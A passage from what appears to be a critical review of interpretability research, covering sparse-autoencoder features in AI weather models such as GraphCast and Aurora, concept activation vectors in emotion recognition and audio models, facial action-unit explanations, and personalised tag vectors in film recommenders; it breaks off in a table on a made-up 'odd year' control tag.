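They also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. This random model had daily and seasonal features too, because the weather has those cycles. They compared each model's 20 most active features by eye. The random model's features mostly stayed in fixed regions, while the trained model's looked more like weather patterns. They did not score the random model's best cyclone feature, which would have shown how much of the 0.48 comes from GraphCast's training and how much from the weather data.

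### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed feature 3243 during a forecast of Hurricane Ida that started on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. At each of the 40 steps of the ten-day forecast, they multiplied the feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the layer's activations unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reproduce.

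Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre, and smaller factors did the reverse. With a factor of 1.5, the storm grew out of control. With the other factors, it kept roughly to its path and weakened over land, as Ida did. Other cyclones responded similarly.

They also checked whether the altered storms were physically possible. Air circling the eye of a hurricane stays in its orbit because the pull towards low pressure roughly balances the outward forces:

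g × dZ/dr = v²/r + f × v

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed, and f reflects the Earth's rotation at that latitude. At 50 km from the eye and about 29°N, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the surface to rise by about 5.5 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 60 metres per second requires 7.8. A 20% stronger wind therefore needs a slope about 42% steeper. A model that raised both by the same percentage would break the balance. When the feature was changed moderately, GraphCast's altered storms kept this balance. They also largely conserved mass and kept the normal balance between pressure and gravity.

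This does not necessarily mean that feature 3243 contains the physics of a hurricane. Eight more layers process the activations after the change, and GraphCast learned from weather that nearly always satisfies these balances, so the later layers might turn almost any disturbance into a balanced storm. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility and call it self-repair.

The experiment shows that scaling this feature can change GraphCast's forecast of Ida. It didn't test scaling any other feature, so the effect may not be specific to this one.

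### Repeating the search with five autoencoders

Feature 3243 came from a single SAE. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs at layer 8 that differed only in their random seed, and another five at each of the other 15 layers. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

They used F1 to measure the overlap between the nodes where a feature is active and the nodes inside the storm's area of gale-force winds. If a feature is active at 30 nodes, a storm covers 20, and 12 nodes are in both, then F1 = 2 × 12 / (30 + 20) = 0.48. A feature's score is its median F1 over 2,115 time steps. MacMillan and Ouellette had instead fitted a classifier to each feature, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

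The best feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five SAEs, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. An analyst using the SAE with the widest lead would find an obvious cyclone feature, while an analyst using the one with the narrowest lead would find two about equally good candidates. Liu and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on the SAE with the highest score, which also had the widest lead.

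We can't tell from this how different the five leading features are. Liu and colleagues deliberately did not match features across SAEs, so some of the five could point in nearly the same direction in GraphCast's activations. The cosine similarities between these features would be easy to compute. Work by Gerasimov and colleagues on other models suggests that features can vary between seeds while the space they span together stays much the same.

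The best feature also tracks only part of a cyclone's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the feature's F1 reached 0.846 on 1 September, when the storm was mature. The feature was weak while Dorian was forming and weakened again near the end, even though the cyclone was present at both stages, so "mature cyclone" would be a better name for it than "cyclone".

Liu and colleagues then asked how many features carry each property of a storm. They looked at its position, its intensity (how far the pressure drops below normal) and the spatial pattern of its pressure. For each property, they divided every feature's score by the total to get its share p, and computed an effective number of features:

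N = 1 / Σp²

N is 1 if one feature has the whole score and 4 if four features share it equally. In the SAE with the clearest cyclone feature, the top four position scores were 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. Their shares of the total are 0.49, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, so N is 3.08. This counts as "about three features" even though the first scores two and a half times as high as the second.

Over all features in that SAE, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure is probably uninformative about GraphCast, because a feature gets credit for intensity if its size is closer to the storm's strength than a feature fixed at zero would be. A feature with a constant moderate value would pass without tracking intensity.

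Liu and colleagues conclude from these numbers that cyclone information is spread over several features, that position and pressure pattern share some of those features, and that this organisation recurs across SAEs even though the features and their ranking change. The first two conclusions are well supported for the SAE they studied most closely, but the evidence for the third is weaker. Among the top four features, N must be between 1 and 4. For the pressure pattern, it ranged from 1.16 to 2.88 across the five SAEs, more than half of the possible range. The organisation may also come from the storms themselves, because a storm's position and its low pressure always coincide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from how GraphCast encodes a storm or how an SAE divides it up.

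The timing result is more informative. Up to layer 7, the leading position feature at each layer matched the storm's current location at least as well as its location six hours later. From layer 8 on, it matched the later location better. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead, so its activations apparently shift from representing the current storm to representing the forecast about halfway through the network.

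Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. For each layer, they trained a linear conversion that let GraphCast's own final stage turn that layer's activations into a weather map. The forecast improved gradually from layer to layer, and large weather patterns took shape before small ones. Two other weather models, Aurora and ArchesWeather, behaved the same way. Because the conversions are themselves trained to produce the forecast, they may do some of the predicting.

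Neither study tests whether GraphCast uses a storm feature. Liu and colleagues say that their results establish "correspondence rather than use", and that showing use would require an intervention.

### Features tied to the model's grid

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, ran such interventions using the SAE from MacMillan and Ouellette's study. They began with features that have no meteorological meaning, which MacMillan and Ouellette had called grid-locked because they are active on parts of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid, and each of six rounds of refinement splits every triangle into four. Nodes from the early rounds keep their long-range connections, so they have more links than later ones.

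Gu and Last identified these features by rotating the weather. If every input field moves 90 degrees east, a storm feature should move too, but a grid-locked feature should stay at the same nodes. For each feature they calculated

s = (correlation if the pattern stays) − (correlation if the pattern follows the weather)

and counted the feature as grid-locked if s was at least 0.5 for all five angles they tried. Six features qualified.

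They set one of these grid-locked features to zero throughout two-day forecasts from six starting dates. The global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a common measure of forecast quality, rose by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature that covers a similar area but follows land instead of the mesh made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects, especially those covering few nodes.

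This is good evidence that a feature can matter to the forecast without matching anything a meteorologist would name. Even an accurate list of GraphCast's weather features would omit such a feature.

The 19% is harder to interpret as a measure of importance. Gu and Last matched the control features by area and connections, but not by the size of the activations they removed. A grid-locked feature is also present at the same nodes in all weather, so the later layers were always trained with it there, and its absence alone may cause some of the extra error. Replacing the feature with its average value instead of zero would test whether its variation carries information.

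Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features might carry local signals to distant parts of the globe. In a preliminary test, however, removing one of these features barely changed the effects of amplifying a storm feature.

### Weakening storms, and the controls

For the storm experiments, Gu and Last chose two features, one associated with convection (strongly rising air) and one with low-level vorticity (rotation of the air near the surface). They ran four-day forecasts of seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly, including Ida. Within 1,500 km of each storm's starting position, they changed the feature's activation f to

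f′ = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

where f_normal is its typical value at that place and time of year without a storm. If f = 5 and f_normal = 1, then α = 0 returns the feature to 1 and α = 2 raises it to 9.

As a cyclone intensifies, its central pressure falls, which meteorologists call deepening. Returning the convection feature to normal reduced deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same with the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. The median reduction was below 0.1 hPa for control features that are active about equally often across the globe.

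The control was too weak to make this contrast decisive. Inside the storms, the control features were only about 2% as active as the convection features. Returning them to normal therefore changed them very little, which nearly guaranteed a small effect. The random control for the PICASSO pathology system probably had the same weakness. Controls need to match the target's activity where the intervention takes place, not just on average over the globe.

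Gu and Last also used a stricter control, pushing the activations in random directions by the same amount as the real intervention. But they ran it only for a group of three convection features, not for the two single features that produced the 2.5 and 3.0 hPa figures. The results are still fair evidence that GraphCast uses these features when it forecasts a storm, since returning them to normal consistently weakens the predicted storm. They don't yet show that an equally large change to other features active in the storm would weaken it less.

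The names "convection" and "vorticity" rest on different evidence. Gu and Last averaged several weather variables over the places and times where each feature was active, and named the feature after the variable that was most unusual there. They checked the match against 127 rotated copies of the feature's pattern and required a clear lead over the second-best variable. On data with no real association, the procedure named only 2.7% of features.

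This method carefully establishes an association, but Gu and Last stress that it doesn't prove a feature represents the variable. Rising air and rotation occur together in a cyclone, and reducing either feature weakens the storm. Doubling groups of convection or vorticity features in the Ida forecast also raised the activation of cyclone feature 3243 by up to 65%. These results would also occur if both features simply represented "strengthening cyclone". One could test the label "convection" by amplifying that feature in ordinary tropical thunderstorms and checking whether the forecast there has more rising air without more rotation.

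### Correcting forecasts that are too weak

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast cyclones intensify, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. They measured the error in each storm's lowest pressure against ERA5. Amplifying the convection feature by the best amount for each storm cut this error by a median of 51%.

A forecaster couldn't choose that strength in advance. The best α was 3 for Hurricane Michael but 1.25 for Typhoon Haiyan, and using 3 for Haiyan would have increased its error more than fivefold. Gu and Last therefore ran a leave-one-out test, choosing α for each storm by what worked best on the other six. They also compared the features with bias correction, a standard method that takes the average error at each forecast time in the other six storms and adjusts the predicted pressure by that amount. The table gives the errors in hPa:

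| Storm | Unmodified | Convection, best α in hindsight | Convection, leave-one-out | Vorticity, leave-one-out | Bias correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
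| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Without hindsight, amplifying convection raised the median error from 6.40 to 7.43. Five of the seven forecasts improved, most of them only slightly, but those for Haishen and Haiyan became much worse.

The vorticity feature did far better. It reduced the error for all seven storms in the leave-one-out test and did nearly as well as bias correction, with a lower error for three of the storms. The selected strength was always 3, the highest Gu and Last tried, so a higher value might have worked better.

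All seven storms had intensified rapidly, which is when GraphCast's forecasts are usually too weak. Any method that strengthens forecast storms will tend to help on such a sample, and bias correction has the same advantage. Neither has been shown to help with ordinary cyclones, where a fixed boost could easily cause false alarms. ERA5 also understates how strong these storms were, because its lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

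Gu and Last see two advantages in amplification over bias correction. The first is that amplification changes the whole forecast storm, not just one reported number, which is an advantage if the winds and rain improve too. The second is that it "locates the intensity error" in particular features, but this doesn't follow from the experiment. If a forecast storm is too weak, anything that strengthens it will reduce the error, whether or not it is related to the cause.

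### Aurora and other weather models

Most of the other work on global models concerns Microsoft's Aurora. Richards and Balan (2026), in *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora’s Encoder*, fitted linear classifiers to the output of its first stage. One classifier distinguished land from sea with 99.87% accuracy on a part of the globe that the classifier hadn't been trained on. This result is less impressive because Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input.

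In a related study, *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) used classifiers to detect extreme heat in Europe and also tested for atmospheric instability. The heat classifiers missed a larger share of cases as the heat became rarer, with recall falling from 0.939 for temperatures above the 75th percentile to 0.775 above the 99th. Richards and Balan conclude that Aurora underestimates rare extremes. But the data came from only ten samples, so the classifiers had few examples of the rarest heat to learn from, and the misses may be due to the classifiers rather than Aurora.

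Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, found that summer and winter separate clearly in the activations of a small version of Aurora, whereas stormy and calm days overlap. They had only 17 stormy days. They also summarised each day's activations over the whole United States, so a storm covering a small part of the country would hardly show. GraphCast's cyclone feature was visible because MacMillan and Ouellette looked at each node separately.

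In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution. When they added nitrogen oxides to the input, the ozone forecast responded roughly as chemistry predicts. But the model also produced chemically inconsistent combinations of gases, and wildfire plumes faded into the background in its forecasts. Its activations remained organised mainly around the weather. SAE features could steer the pollution forecast, but they didn't correspond neatly to single chemical processes, much as the grid-locked features described earlier influenced forecasts without having a clear physical meaning.

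A feature's location matters when naming it, as a heatwave feature in SONNY, a smaller forecasting model, shows. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) trained an SAE in which each feature learns its own response curve. One feature was most active over western Europe during the record heat of June 2019. Adding its direction to the model's activations warmed the forecast by an average of 1.42°C over Europe, and by more than 3°C in parts of France and Spain.

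Cheon steered only the heatwave feature, so steering along many other directions might also warm Europe. The feature's name is uncertain too, since it could represent "western Europe in summer" or "high pressure over western Europe". A simple first check would be to see whether it responds to heatwaves on other continents. Cheon writes in the summary that steering also confirmed a typhoon feature, but the experiments don't include that test.

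### Fine-tuning only where a concept is active

Further training on typhoons can improve typhoon forecasts but make forecasts of ordinary weather worse. In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to limit this damage in Baguan, Alibaba's global weather model. For a set of extreme cases, they searched for the smallest changes to the active features that would bring the forecast closer to what happened. They selected the features that needed to change most, then trained a small added module that works only where at least one of those features is strongly active.

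The error in three-day forecasts of typhoons from 2022, which were kept out of training, fell by 9.3% for central pressure and 4.8% for wind speed. Forecasts of other variables hardly changed.

They also tested whether the choice of features matters. The average pressure error over three ocean regions was 86.5 Pa with the features the full method selected, 91.4 Pa with the module always switched on and 93.9 Pa with randomly chosen features. A simpler statistical way of choosing features gave 88.1 Pa. The full method's average ranged from 84.8 to 87.8 Pa across three random seeds, so it is probably better than random selection but may not be better than the statistical method.

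A language model that also reads images named the features from maps of where they were active. Some names are surprising, such as "polar vortex edge filamentation" for a selected feature that was active in 62% of typhoon cases. The polar vortex is far from the tropical seas where typhoons form. The feature may reflect a real long-distance connection, or its name may be wrong. The fine-tuning works whether or not the name is right, because the module responds to the feature's activation, not its name.

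## Emotion recognition from faces, voices and words

An emotion recognition model assigns a label such as "angry" or "sad" to a face, a recording or a sentence. These labels are people's judgements, because nobody can look up what a speaker felt in the way weather researchers can check a cyclone feature against maps of where the storms were. Asokan, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied TCAV to such a model in *Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors*. They chose their concept examples largely by emotion label, so a vector named "facial variation" may only represent the emotions the model predicts.

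### Concepts built from emotion labels

The model was trained on IEMOCAP, a collection of scripted and improvised conversations involving ten speakers. Each utterance is labelled happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited or frustrated. The model processes the words, voice and video separately, taking neighbouring utterances into account, and then combines them. It was 57.5% accurate with all three inputs, 53.7% with words alone, 47.4% with voice alone and 41.7% with video alone.

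Asokan and colleagues tested one concept for each kind of input:

| Concept | Positive examples | Negative examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facial variation | Happy, excited and frustrated utterances | Neutral utterances |
| Voice pitch | Happy, excited and frustrated utterances above 250 Hz | Neutral utterances |
| Word polarity | Happy, neutral and excited utterances | Sad, angry and frustrated utterances |

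They also scored the words with a sentiment program to measure polarity. They looked at a small sample of the videos and assumed, without measuring facial variation, that happy, excited and frustrated speakers move their faces more than neutral ones.

A simplified example shows why this is circular. Suppose a layer has one activation for each emotion, in the order happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited, frustrated, and contains no information about faces. The average positive example is (1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3) and the average negative example is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The "facial variation" vector then points along

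v = (1/3, 0, −1, 0, 1/3, 1/3)

If the output for "happy" equals the first activation, its gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the sensitivity is 1/3 for every input, so "happy" gets a TCAV score of 1. For "neutral" the sensitivity is −1, so the score is 0. The layer contains no information about faces, yet a researcher would reach the plausible conclusion that facial variation makes the model predict happiness rather than neutrality.

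The pitch examples are somewhat better because the 250 Hz threshold ensures that the positives are high-pitched, but they also differ from the negatives in emotion. Adult men typically speak at about 90–155 Hz and adult women at about 165–255 Hz, so most of the positives probably came from women. The "pitch" vector could therefore represent pitch, emotion, the speaker's sex or a mixture. Comparing high-pitched with low-pitched utterances by the same speaker, within the same emotion, would control for emotion and sex.

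### Results that contradict the textbook

Asokan and colleagues expected high pitch to go with anger, frustration and excitement, and low pitch with sadness. In the layer that processes only the voice, anger (0.865) and frustration (0.726) did have the highest pitch scores, though excitement did not have a high one. In the layer that combines all three inputs, the pattern broke down:

| Emotion | Pitch score, combined layer | Significant? |
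| --- | --- | --- |
| Sad | 1.0 | Yes |
| Neutral | 0.988 | No |
| Frustrated | 0.875 | Yes |
| Happy | 0.843 | Yes |

Sadness got the highest possible score, although it should go with low pitch. The neutral score is even stranger, because neutral utterances were the negative examples for this concept. The neutral score was also not significant, so even a TCAV score of 0.988 may be no different from what a meaningless vector would get.

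Facial variation also had unexpected scores. In the combined layer, it strongly influenced happiness and sadness but had much less influence on excitement and frustration, even though those two made up two thirds of the emotions used as positive examples. The vectors therefore don't behave as neatly as the one in the simplified example, and it is unclear what they represent.

Asokan and colleagues attributed the pitch results to the data, noting that some happy and sad utterances in IEMOCAP have a higher pitch than some angry or excited ones. They attributed the facial variation results to the approximate concept examples and the model's poor accuracy on video. These explanations may be right, but they also concluded that emotion networks "make use of human-understandable concepts for classification, just like humans". No result could have counted against this conclusion if they count expected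 scores as support and blame unexpected ones on the examples. They also write that no concept was significant for every emotion, although they report that facial variation was significant for every emotion in both layers.

The significance test is not enough to support the conclusion. They fitted 30 vectors per concept and compared their scores with those of 50 vectors fitted to randomly labelled activations, requiring a significant difference in at least 40 of the 50 comparisons. Passing shows only that the concept's scores differ from those of arbitrary vectors. A vector that separates happy, excited and frustrated utterances from neutral ones could easily pass, whatever concept it is named after, because emotion labels are not random.

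A better control for pitch would drop the pitch threshold and fit a vector to any 620 happy, excited and frustrated utterances, the same number of positives as in the original, with the same neutral utterances as negatives. If this vector scored about the same as the original, the "pitch" scores would have little to do with pitch. One could test whether the model uses pitch by raising or lowering the pitch of a recording and checking whether the predicted emotion changes.

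### A speech model with editable concepts

Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, built a concept bottleneck model from existing tools, with each concept as a separate input. One program transcribes the words, and another measures the average pitch and intensity (loudness) and how much each varies over the utterance. Speech rate is the number of words divided by the duration. A further tool estimates the speaker's age and sex. The system converts the acoustic measurements into five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and writes everything into a prompt. A language model then predicts an emotion from the prompt.

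The pitch value does represent pitch, because a standard speech-analysis program measured it. Leakage is also less of a concern than in the jointly trained knee models, since none of the tools was trained on emotion labels. The speaker concepts are less reliable. In the one dataset with recorded ages, the estimated age band was correct for only 35.9% of utterances. Because the five pitch levels are the same for all speakers, "very high" will often mean that the speaker is a woman, though the language model also receives the speaker's estimated sex.

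Zhang and Hain tested three language models on three datasets. In CREMA-D, actors speak twelve fixed, neutral sentences in six emotions, so only the voice conveys the emotion. In IEMOCAP and in MELD, which consists of television dialogue, the words convey emotion too. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, after fine-tuning. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual emotions, in per cent:

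| Input | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 11.28 | 70.26 | 37.19 |
| Acoustic concepts | 42.18 | 45.17 | 13.71 |
| Transcript and acoustic concepts | 44.51 | 74.97 | 38.48 |
| All concepts, including age and sex | 45.57 | 74.58 | 37.98 |
| The audio itself | 78.67 | 82.66 | 41.07 |

Without fine-tuning, adding the transcript worsened performance on CREMA-D. Another model, Qwen2.5, scored 27.88 from the acoustic concepts alone but only 5.87 when it also received the transcript, because it then labelled most utterances neutral. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for a similar bias towards words in models that take audio directly.

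To test which acoustic concepts matter, Zhang and Hain deleted one at a time from the prompt and left the fine-tuned model unchanged. On CREMA-D, deleting any of the five lowered Qwen2.5's score by 2.49 to 6.30 points, and speech rate mattered most. Across the three models, 48% of "neutral" predictions changed to "disgust" when speech rate was deleted, and all of these changes were for utterances at the two fastest levels. This fits the data, in which 37.0% of neutral utterances but only 11.9% of disgusted ones are at the fastest level.

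On MELD, no deletion changed the overall score by more than 0.3 points. But deleting the intensity level changed 7% of "happy" predictions to "neutral", and changed other predictions from "neutral" to "happy". Anyone looking only at the overall score would have wrongly concluded that the model ignores loudness.

These deletions directly test whether the model uses a concept, which Asokan and colleagues never did. But the model was fine-tuned only on prompts with every concept filled in, so a missing line may itself change some answers. Replacing "very fast" with "medium" would keep the prompt in its usual form. Speech rate may also matter only because of how the CREMA-D actors spoke, since average speech rate is nearly the same across emotions in MELD.

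The explanations apply only to the new model. On CREMA-D, the same language model scored 33 points higher when given the audio itself, so the audio version probably uses properties of the voice that the five descriptions leave out. It may use speech rate differently or not at all.

### What existing speech models do with the voice

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven existing audio models, which take a recording and answer questions about it in text. The recordings were of volunteers reading neutral sentences while holding a hand in near-freezing or warm water. When asked whether the speaker was in pain, all seven models performed at chance. When the speakers said their pain rating aloud, the models were 89–99.7% accurate.

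The recordings and the early layers did contain the information. A classifier fitted to an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni detected pain with 74.1% accuracy in speakers it had not been trained on, but accuracy declined in later layers. Li and colleagues also compared each speaker's pitch and loudness with that speaker's own average, which avoids the problem with a fixed threshold such as 250 Hz.

Emotion seems to remain readable deeper in the network than pain does. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four audio models on recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words with a different emotion or intonation. They could read the right category from a late layer in eight of eleven combinations of model and task. In seven of the eleven, however, the voice improved the model's answers less than a written description of the emotion or intonation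 did, or not at all.

Peng and Nuchged then added a direction for the emotion or intonation to the activations, and the answers always shifted the expected way. The late layers therefore contain directions that can change the answer. This is a more limited finding than that networks use human concepts, because the edit pushed answers towards a category whether or not that category was correct.

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) also used emotion labels to choose what to test, but they named the result after the emotion. They looked for neurons (individual activations) that were active more or less often for one emotion than for the others, and switched off the 0.5% that stood out most. With the two best selection methods, accuracy on that emotion fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy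 on the other emotions changed by no more than 2 points on average.

Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control. In one model, switching off the most frequently active neurons cut accuracy by about 35 points for every emotion. The more convincing control is that switching off the neurons linked to one emotion had little effect on the others. This shows that the models use those neurons to recognise that particular emotion, but not whether the neurons respond to pitch, loudness or the words.

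### Explanations based on facial muscles

For faces, the usual concepts are action units, the visible muscle movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System, such as raising the inner eyebrows or wrinkling the nose. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether action units help people understand a model. Each of the 280 participants saw 28 photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, and guessed the model's answer for each. People who saw a written list of action units guessed significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Highlighting parts of the face without the list did not significantly help.

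The study shows that the lists are informative, but not that the model uses the action units. A second network produced each list, and one of its inputs was the emotion the first network had predicted. The list could therefore reveal the prediction even if the first network had not used any information about those muscles.

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, built a new model to address this problem. It converts a face into one number per action unit and predicts from those numbers alone, so it is a kind of concept bottleneck. During training, the researchers set one unit at a time to zero and recalculated the output. For pain, with y as the original output and y_k as the output without unit k, they added two penalties:

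penalty for a unit that should matter = max(0, γ − (y − y_k))

penalty for a unit that should not matter = (y − y_k)²

Here γ is the drop in output they require. If γ = 1 and removing a lowered brow reduces the output from 2.0 to 1.6, the drop is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6.

The units that should matter for pain came from a standard formula, the Prkachin–Solomon score:

pain = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, lip raising) + eye closure

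Huynh and colleagues used 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, testing each person with a model trained on the others. The table compares their model with an identical one trained without the penalties:

| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap between the units the model relied on and the six in the formula | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Removing a relevant unit changed the output in the right direction | 0.43 | 0.59 |
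| Removing an irrelevant unit left the output almost unchanged | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| AUC for detecting pain | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The first row shows that a bottleneck alone does not ensure that a model relies on the right action units. Without the penalties, the model had all the action units available and detected pain slightly better, but it mostly relied on the wrong ones.

The improvement is real, but the test is partly circular because the same formula defines which frames count as painful, which units the penalties favour and which units the researchers look for afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the test measures fidelity to a structure they supplied, not whether the model can discover it. The penalties also don't match the formula exactly. If a face has cheek raising at 1 and eyelid tightening at 3, the formula counts only the eyelid tightening, so removing the cheek movement leaves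 the pain score unchanged. The training still penalises the model unless its output drops.

A second experiment, by Huynh and colleagues, shows what happens when the supplied structure is wrong. They trained models to recognise seven expressions, including neutral, using a table of which units belong to which emotion. When they shuffled the table, the model learned to follow the shuffled version, with an agreement of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the true one. Its macro-F1 was 0.24, no worse than the 0.21 of a model trained with an established table from the psychology of facial expression, so the task score did not reveal that the explanations were wrong.

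The established table did make the explanations describe the face more accurately. With it, 59% of the units the model relied on were active in the photograph, compared with 24% for a table learned from noisy labels and 50% for a model trained without the penalties.

Huynh and colleagues added a small language model to write the explanation as a sentence. When they trained it only to name which action units were active, removing a unit inside the model removed it from the sentence just 6% of the time. This rose to 62% when they made the words for inactive units very unlikely to appear. An ordinary language model that received the action units as text, with no special training, did about as well on a similar test. Deleting a relevant unit from the text changed its predicted emotion as expected 57% of the time.

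All of these tests changed numbers inside the model or words in a prompt. Huynh and colleagues leave editing the photographs to future work. Smoothing a lowered brow in the photograph would also show whether the number labelled "brow lowering" changes when the brow does.

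## Film recommendations and subjective tags

Viewers disagree about whether a film is funny at least as much as listeners disagree about whether a speaker sounds angry. A recommender system has to handle subjective words like "funny" if people are to ask it for "something funnier". In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) used concept activation vectors (CAVs) to connect these words to a film recommender, and tried to work out what each user means by them.

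### A model in which sensitivity is exact

The recommender learns only from star ratings. It gives each user a list of numbers, u, and each film a list of the same length, v. To predict how the user would rate the film, it multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up:

score = u · v

Suppose a CAV c, of length 1, represents "violent". Moving the film's vector a distance e along c gives

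u · (v + ec) = u · v + e(u · c)

so the score changes by exactly e(u · c), however large the step. With u = (2, 1), v = (1, 2) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 4 and u · c is 2, so a step of 0.1 raises the score to 4.2. In most of the networks discussed so far, a gradient could only estimate this change. The sensitivity is also the same for every film, so a TCAV score for one user could only be 0 or 1. It varies between users, some of whom like violent films and some of whom don't.

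The vector c may not represent "violent". Suppose the first coordinate measures violence and the second measures spectacle, and c is (0.6, 0.8) because films tagged "violent" also tend to be spectacular. A user who dislikes violence but loves spectacle has u = (−1, 1). Then u · c = −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and an explanation based on c would wrongly report that this user likes violent films, because c mixes violence with spectacle.

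Real films also differ in directions other than c. If two films' vectors differ by ec + r, where r is the rest of the difference, their scores differ by e(u · c) + u · r, and the second term may well be larger. The recommender can only offer films that exist, so a user who asks for less violence may also get a slower or older film.

The simple formula cannot represent a preference for moderately violent films, because a user's predicted rating keeps rising with violence if u · c is positive. Göpfert and colleagues therefore also fitted CAVs to hidden layers of a neural network that computes the film vectors. This allows for moderate preferences, but the calculated effect of a step is then only approximate.

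### Disagreement over degree and over meaning

Göpfert and colleagues call properties like "funny" and "violent" "soft attributes", because no agreed source lists which films have them. They learned these attributes from the tags that users of the film site MovieLens give to films. The data contained 20 million ratings and 465,000 uses of tags, and 164 tags were common enough to study. For "violent", the positive examples are films that a user tagged "violent", and the negatives are films that the same user tagged only with other words. The negatives are partly guesswork, since someone who tags a film "world war 2" may also find it violent.

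Two people can agree on which of two films is more violent but set the bar at different heights. Say three films have violence levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. User A tags anything above 0.4 and user B anything above 0.7. The film at 0.5 is then a positive example from A and a negative one from B, which an ordinary classifier has to treat as an error. Göpfert and colleagues instead compared films within each user's tags. A's tags place the films at 0.5 and 0.8 above the one at 0.2, and B's place the film at 0.8 above the other two, so there is no conflict. For each pair, training minimises

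log(1 + exp(−c · (v_tagged − v_untagged)))

which is small when the tagged film lies much further along c. A user's personal version of the tag is this shared direction plus their own threshold, chosen to misclassify as few of their tags as possible.

Thresholds can't help if one person uses "funny" to mean slapstick and another uses it to mean dry satire. Göpfert and colleagues therefore divide the users into groups and fit a separate CAV to each group. They move each user to the group whose CAV best orders that user's films, refit the CAVs, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They add groups only as long as the fit improves noticeably. Each user's personal version of the tag is their group's CAV.

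### Tests on artificial users, tags and human raters

The first test used 25,000 artificial users and 10,000 items with known properties. CAVs fitted to pairs ordered 96.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Their rank correlation with the true property was 0.674, compared with 0.569 for ordinary classifiers. When the researchers gave one tag three meanings, a single CAV ordered only 61.5% of pairs correctly and had a correlation of 0.042. Grouping the users raised these figures to 92.2% and 0.466. Grouping made almost no difference for tags with one meaning.

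On MovieLens, CAVs fitted to pairs of films put 80.3% of held-out pairs in the correct order, while ordinary classifiers were 72.7% accurate. Göpfert and colleagues take the gap as a hint that users set different thresholds, but the change of measure could explain all of it, because ordering a pair is easier than classifying a single film. If the scores of tagged and untagged films follow two bell curves of equal width, a classifier that is right 72.7% of the time will order 80.3% of pairs correctly.

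A made-up tag served as a control. Göpfert and colleagues tagged films "odd year" if they came out in an odd-numbered year, which presumably has nothing to do with anyone's taste. The CAV ordered 50.5% of pairs correctly, so the method doesn't find a direction for just any word. Grouping the users raised this to 59.3%, although "odd year" has only one meaning, so grouping can apparently gain almost nine points by fitting noise. The table compares this with real genres and with tags that the researchers had merged, such as "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" into "monsters":

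| Tag | One CAV | Separate CAVs for groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd year | 50.5% | 59.3% |
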